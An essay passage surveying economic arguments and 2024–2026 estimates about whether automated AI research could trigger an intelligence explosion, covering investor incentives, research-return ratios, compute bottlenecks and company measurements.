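Miller, of Smith College, wrote "Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity" for the book by Eden and colleagues. He assumed that a company trying to build human-level AI would have one of three outcomes. It might fail and lose its investors' money. It might achieve "riches", a profitable AI in a world where money still has value. Or its AI might go "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a sudden intelligence explosion, and wipe out the value of all earlier investments. Those investments could become worthless because everyone was dead, nothing was scarce any more, or the new rulers ignored old property rights.

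A small investor can't change whether a foom happens. After one, shares in the company and government bonds would be equally worthless, so an investor choosing between them should ignore that possibility. Miller compared a development plan that has a 50% chance of riches and a 50% chance of failure with one that has a 98% chance of a foom, a 1% chance of riches and a 1% chance of failure. Under both plans, the shares beat the bonds in half of the cases where money still matters. Self-interested investors should therefore find the plans equally attractive, even if they would die in a foom.

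The prospect of a deadly foom could even make it easier for a company to raise money. If the company could choose between making money and setting off a foom once it had built its AI, investors would believe a promise to make money if the foom would kill everyone, but not if it would create a utopia, which even they would prefer. So a company might have a financial reason to avoid methods that would make its AI friendly.

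Miller also argued that competition would make companies less careful. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that a rival will destroy the world with 90% probability if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. A company's choices matter only if the rival doesn't destroy the world, and in nine out of ten of those cases AI is hard to build. The company should therefore plan as if AI were hard to build, and make its machine more powerful than it would without a rival. The rival can reason the same way. Miller thought that having to share the profits might make companies more cautious again, but that two competing armies would take even greater risks.

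In his commentary, Hanson accepted Miller's logic but found the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller had imagined one company developing the whole system in one go and remaking the world before anyone could react. Hanson also thought a privately held company was more likely to attempt such a project than a publicly traded one. He noted that controlling shareholders managed 83.2% of private companies in the United States, and that such an owner would probably consider what would happen after money lost its value.

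Hanson's point about owners is only partly reassuring. An owner who would die in a catastrophe has a reason to prevent one, but bears only a tiny share of the harm to everyone else and may expect a rival to go ahead anyway. Hanson's objection about speed is more important. An AI could remake the world overnight only if returns were high and each round of improvement were short. Miller assumed high returns without giving evidence for them. If progress were slower, investors could sell their shares and governments could step in.

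### Caplan's reasons to yawn

Caplan, of George Mason University, responded to the e-book of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on Econlib (2013) with "two obvious reasons to yawn." First, he argued, intelligent creatures don't seem to become more intelligent. Adults with high IQs don't raise them, even if they spend their careers studying intelligence. Second, self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so the gains should shrink.

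Some readers replied that people do become more capable, through study, computers and better organisations. Others said that people can't change how their brains work, while a machine could change its software. One commenter noticed that these replies conflict. The human record shows no explosion, which is evidence about the returns if people are already improving themselves, but only weak evidence about machines if they can't. The second reply is better, because AI developers can already build a better version of the system they study, and Caplan's high-IQ adults can't.

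Caplan's claim about levelling off is probably true, but he doesn't specify the level, and a process that stops at a thousand times human ability also levels off. To make the claim an objection, he would have needed to show that the gains shrink quickly near the human level.

### Growth economists start from their own models

In a 2015 working paper, William Nordhaus of Yale asked whether the world was approaching an economic singularity, in which ever cheaper computing makes growth accelerate sharply. In his model, whether this happens depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If the price of computing halves and buyers use four times as much of it relative to other inputs, computing's share of spending rises, and its rapid progress matters more and more to the economy. If they use only 1.4 times as much, its share falls, and the slower parts of the economy hold growth back.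 Nordhaus compared such predictions with economic data and concluded that a singularity was not near. But data on a whole economy would not reveal an acceleration inside AI laboratories until their products had spread.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out conditions for explosive growth in a 2017 paper on AI. They treated production and research as collections of tasks, some of which machines can do. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that they emphasised full automation because essential tasks that machines can't do would otherwise take up a growing share of costs and limit growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Muehlhauser and Salamon had described the same problem in their footnote on bottlenecks.

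Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors studied diminishing returns in a 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research. Thorstad used this finding to argue against the intelligence explosion. But Bloom and his co-authors studied human researchers, whose numbers do not rise automatically when their research succeeds.

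Cunningham and eight co-authors, most of them at universities, trace the economics of self-improving AI to the 2017 paper and a 2023 report by Tom Davidson. They credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and cite his writing from 2001 and 2008, along with Good's 1965 article and a 2008 article by Hanson. They cite neither Yudkowsky's 2013 report nor any chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. So although they use the Institute circle's name for the problem, their mathematics comes from growth economics. They also point out that Good ignored diminishing returns, a problem Yudkowsky had tried to address.

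### The research equation

Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for research in 1995. Applied to AI software, it can be written

d*S*/d*t* = *cR*ᵃ*S*¹⁻ᵇ

*S* is software efficiency, which doubles when a new method achieves the same performance with half the computing power. *R* is research effort, and *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder research gets as software improves. If *b* is 1 and research effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves every time software efficiency doubles.

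The ratio *r* is *a*/*b*. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 2ᵃ, but the harder work divides it by 2ᵇ. Growth therefore speeds up if *a* is larger than *b*, which puts *r* above 1, and slows down if *b* is larger.

This is the equation d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵖ from the discussion of Yudkowsky's report, with *p* equal to 1 + *a* − *b*. When *r* is below 1, software keeps improving without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, by contrast, the gains add up to a finite total when *k* is below 1.

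Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Computer chips show that *r* can be high even when research gets harder. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, for a total of about 21 doublings, while the research effort needed to sustain this rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That gives an *r* of about 5. Chip research didn't explode because denser chips don't automatically provide more chip designers. If machines did all the design work and their number grew with the density of chips, the equation would predict acceleration until factories or physics limited it.

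Software efficiency can be measured in a definite unit, unlike "intelligence" in Yudkowsky's report. But *r* measures only how many more researchers an improvement can supply, whereas Yudkowsky mainly wanted to know what a better mind could discover.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated *r* for AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gathered records of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed result had fallen. Efficiency had doubled every 15 or 16 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation, and about every eight months in training language models. The price of running language models of equal quality had halved every 3.6 months, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for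 both training and running. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of researchers, which would put *r* above 1.

Tadepalli compared their estimate with others by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column of the table, which none of them calculated, illustrates how long ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take at the central value. It assumes that AI does all the research on fixed hardware, that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and that the first doubling takes six months.

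| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 | 5 to 1.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10.3 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.9 |
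| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4.1 |

Most of the central values are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The lowest central value comes from chess, which Yudkowsky had used to show how much can be gained from better algorithms. Ten doublings would take about 1,800 years at the bottom of Tadepalli's range and about a year and a half at the top. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary and concludes that an explosion driven by software is possible. The estimates support that conclusion, but they can't show that such an explosion is likely.

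Part of the uncertainty is about what to count as research effort. Tadepalli's central estimate divides efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year by staff growth of about 2.4 times a year. But AI companies also use more and more chips for experiments. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, and if research effort grew that fast, the same efficiency figure would give an *r* of 0.77. Staff numbers also include people who don't do research. If those people account for much of the hiring, research effort has grown more slowly than staff numbers, and *r* is higher.

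The measure of efficiency is also uncertain. Many estimates rely on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses, with scores of 127 and 149. Most of these gains must have come from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, so estimates based only on pretraining miss them. But some of the gains may have required extra computing power in those stages, so they can't all count as better software.

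### More researchers or better ones?

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would make some number of first-year computer science students equal to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. In his model, an explosion occurs only if both improve fast enough.

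If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli therefore doesn't require full automation, as long as the human share of the work shrinks quickly. When AI does a share *f* of the tasks and has unlimited efficiency, the most that research can speed up is

(1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

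where *σ* measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If *σ* is 0, so that every task is indispensable in fixed proportions, this is 1/(1 − *f*), the limit from Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value for *σ* is 0.61. With half of the tasks automated, the limit then rises from 2 to about 6, and with nine-tenths automated it rises from 10 to about 370. He took the value from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, so it may not fit AI research.

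Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from task length. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculated from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. He attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to computing power.

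On Tadepalli's central figures, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the limit set by human work about elevenfold. An explosion requires each to at least double, and efficiency only just does. He also ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't.

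He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. But long research projects may be hard for reasons other than their length, such as the need to choose a promising question, and a suite of 96 tasks can't represent all of AI research. The model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for training and experiments, so it can't rule out a bottleneck there.

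### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would now keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. They multiplied three quantities: the return to research (*r* under another name), the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

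They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research effort both seemed to grow about threefold a year. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, the score rises by 6.5 points each time a model's effective computing power grows by a factor of about 2.7. On these figures, each one-point gain in score has to increase research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

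The actual gain appears to be less than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed between the two releases reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The authors think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain comes to only about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would require a roughly tenfold increase over the 16 points.

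This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate of threefold a year, but they also list one of tenfold. At the higher rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. At another rate they list, 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. The calculation therefore can't rule out a self-sustaining loop, though one is less likely because the survey's productivity figure is generous. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to increase, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had.

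Acceleration could also be brief. If AI improves one part of a training system while another part stays the same, the unimproved part eventually takes up most of the computing power. Software that already uses 50% of its chips' capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and think that AI might accelerate at easily checked work, such as optimising code, long before it does at everything else.

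### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Economists often describe two inputs, such as research labor and computing power, with a formula in which a number *ρ* measures how well one can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where *ρ* is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

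The limit is very sensitive to *ρ*. If researchers and chips have equal weight, the limit is 2^(−1/*ρ*), which is 32 when *ρ* is −0.2, 4 when it is −0.5, and 2 when it is −1. A limit of 30 would still allow ten years of progress in four months, but a limit of 2 would rule out anything that could reasonably be called an explosion.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, using changes in the relative prices of the two at leading AI companies. In the basic version of their model, each could replace the other well, but they hardly could in a version that assumed useful experiments must grow with the size of the newest AI models. The data come from too few companies to show which version is right.

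Eth and Davidson argued that better software would ease the shortage of computing power, because more efficient algorithms reduce the amount needed for experiments and training runs. This holds if researchers can test an idea on a small model. If each test has to use as many chips as a leading model, better algorithms may improve the results without increasing the number of tests. Ho and Whitfill concluded in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing data couldn't settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues suggested testing it by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. They acknowledged that this would be expensive, and proposed a cheaper substitute: asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

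Some algorithms also help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If much of past progress came from such algorithms, it depended on growing hardware, and progress would be slower without that growth. Davidson accepts this, but guesses that companies measure progress every few months, too short a time for training runs to grow much, so their figures would be only slightly too high. That conclusion is reasonable if his guess is correct, but he has no data from the companies to confirm it.

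Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish also called computing power an important foundation for AI research. The 10²⁶ figure covers final training runs, not the experiments that produced the algorithms, so these statements do not by themselves show that chips matter less than many people thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final runs and about 90% for experiments. A modest final run can therefore follow a very large amount of experimental computing.

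### What the companies measured in 2026

OpenAI's figures for November show a large rise in the work AI does. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents' daily work per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved, so the success rates don't measure the models alone.

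Agent labour had grown elevenfold, but the models' rate of improvement had risen far less. OpenAI calculated that leading models had gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the capability index since August 2025, about 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of that difference may come from the different versions of the index. Much of the growth in agent labour was too recent to affect models that were already finished, so the comparison probably understates what the agents will contribute. Even so, it fits the view that agents mostly speed up work that wasn't the main constraint.

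Earlier jumps in the index show that progress can speed up without this feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, before agents were doing much research. The change roughly coincided with the first models trained to reason step by step. Human researchers had found a new method, and companies devoted more computing power to it.

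The strongest sign of a feedback loop is METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast at Anthropic. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its own research, but the two results are compatible, because the companies may use AI differently and the results measure different things. Neither result shows whether the loop sustains itself, since all the leading companies were also adding chips and staff, and economists would have to separate the effect of those additions from the effect of AI.

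Companies keep most of the data needed for that secret. Tadepalli found that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model, more than all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to publish that rate and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even with access to that evidence, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.
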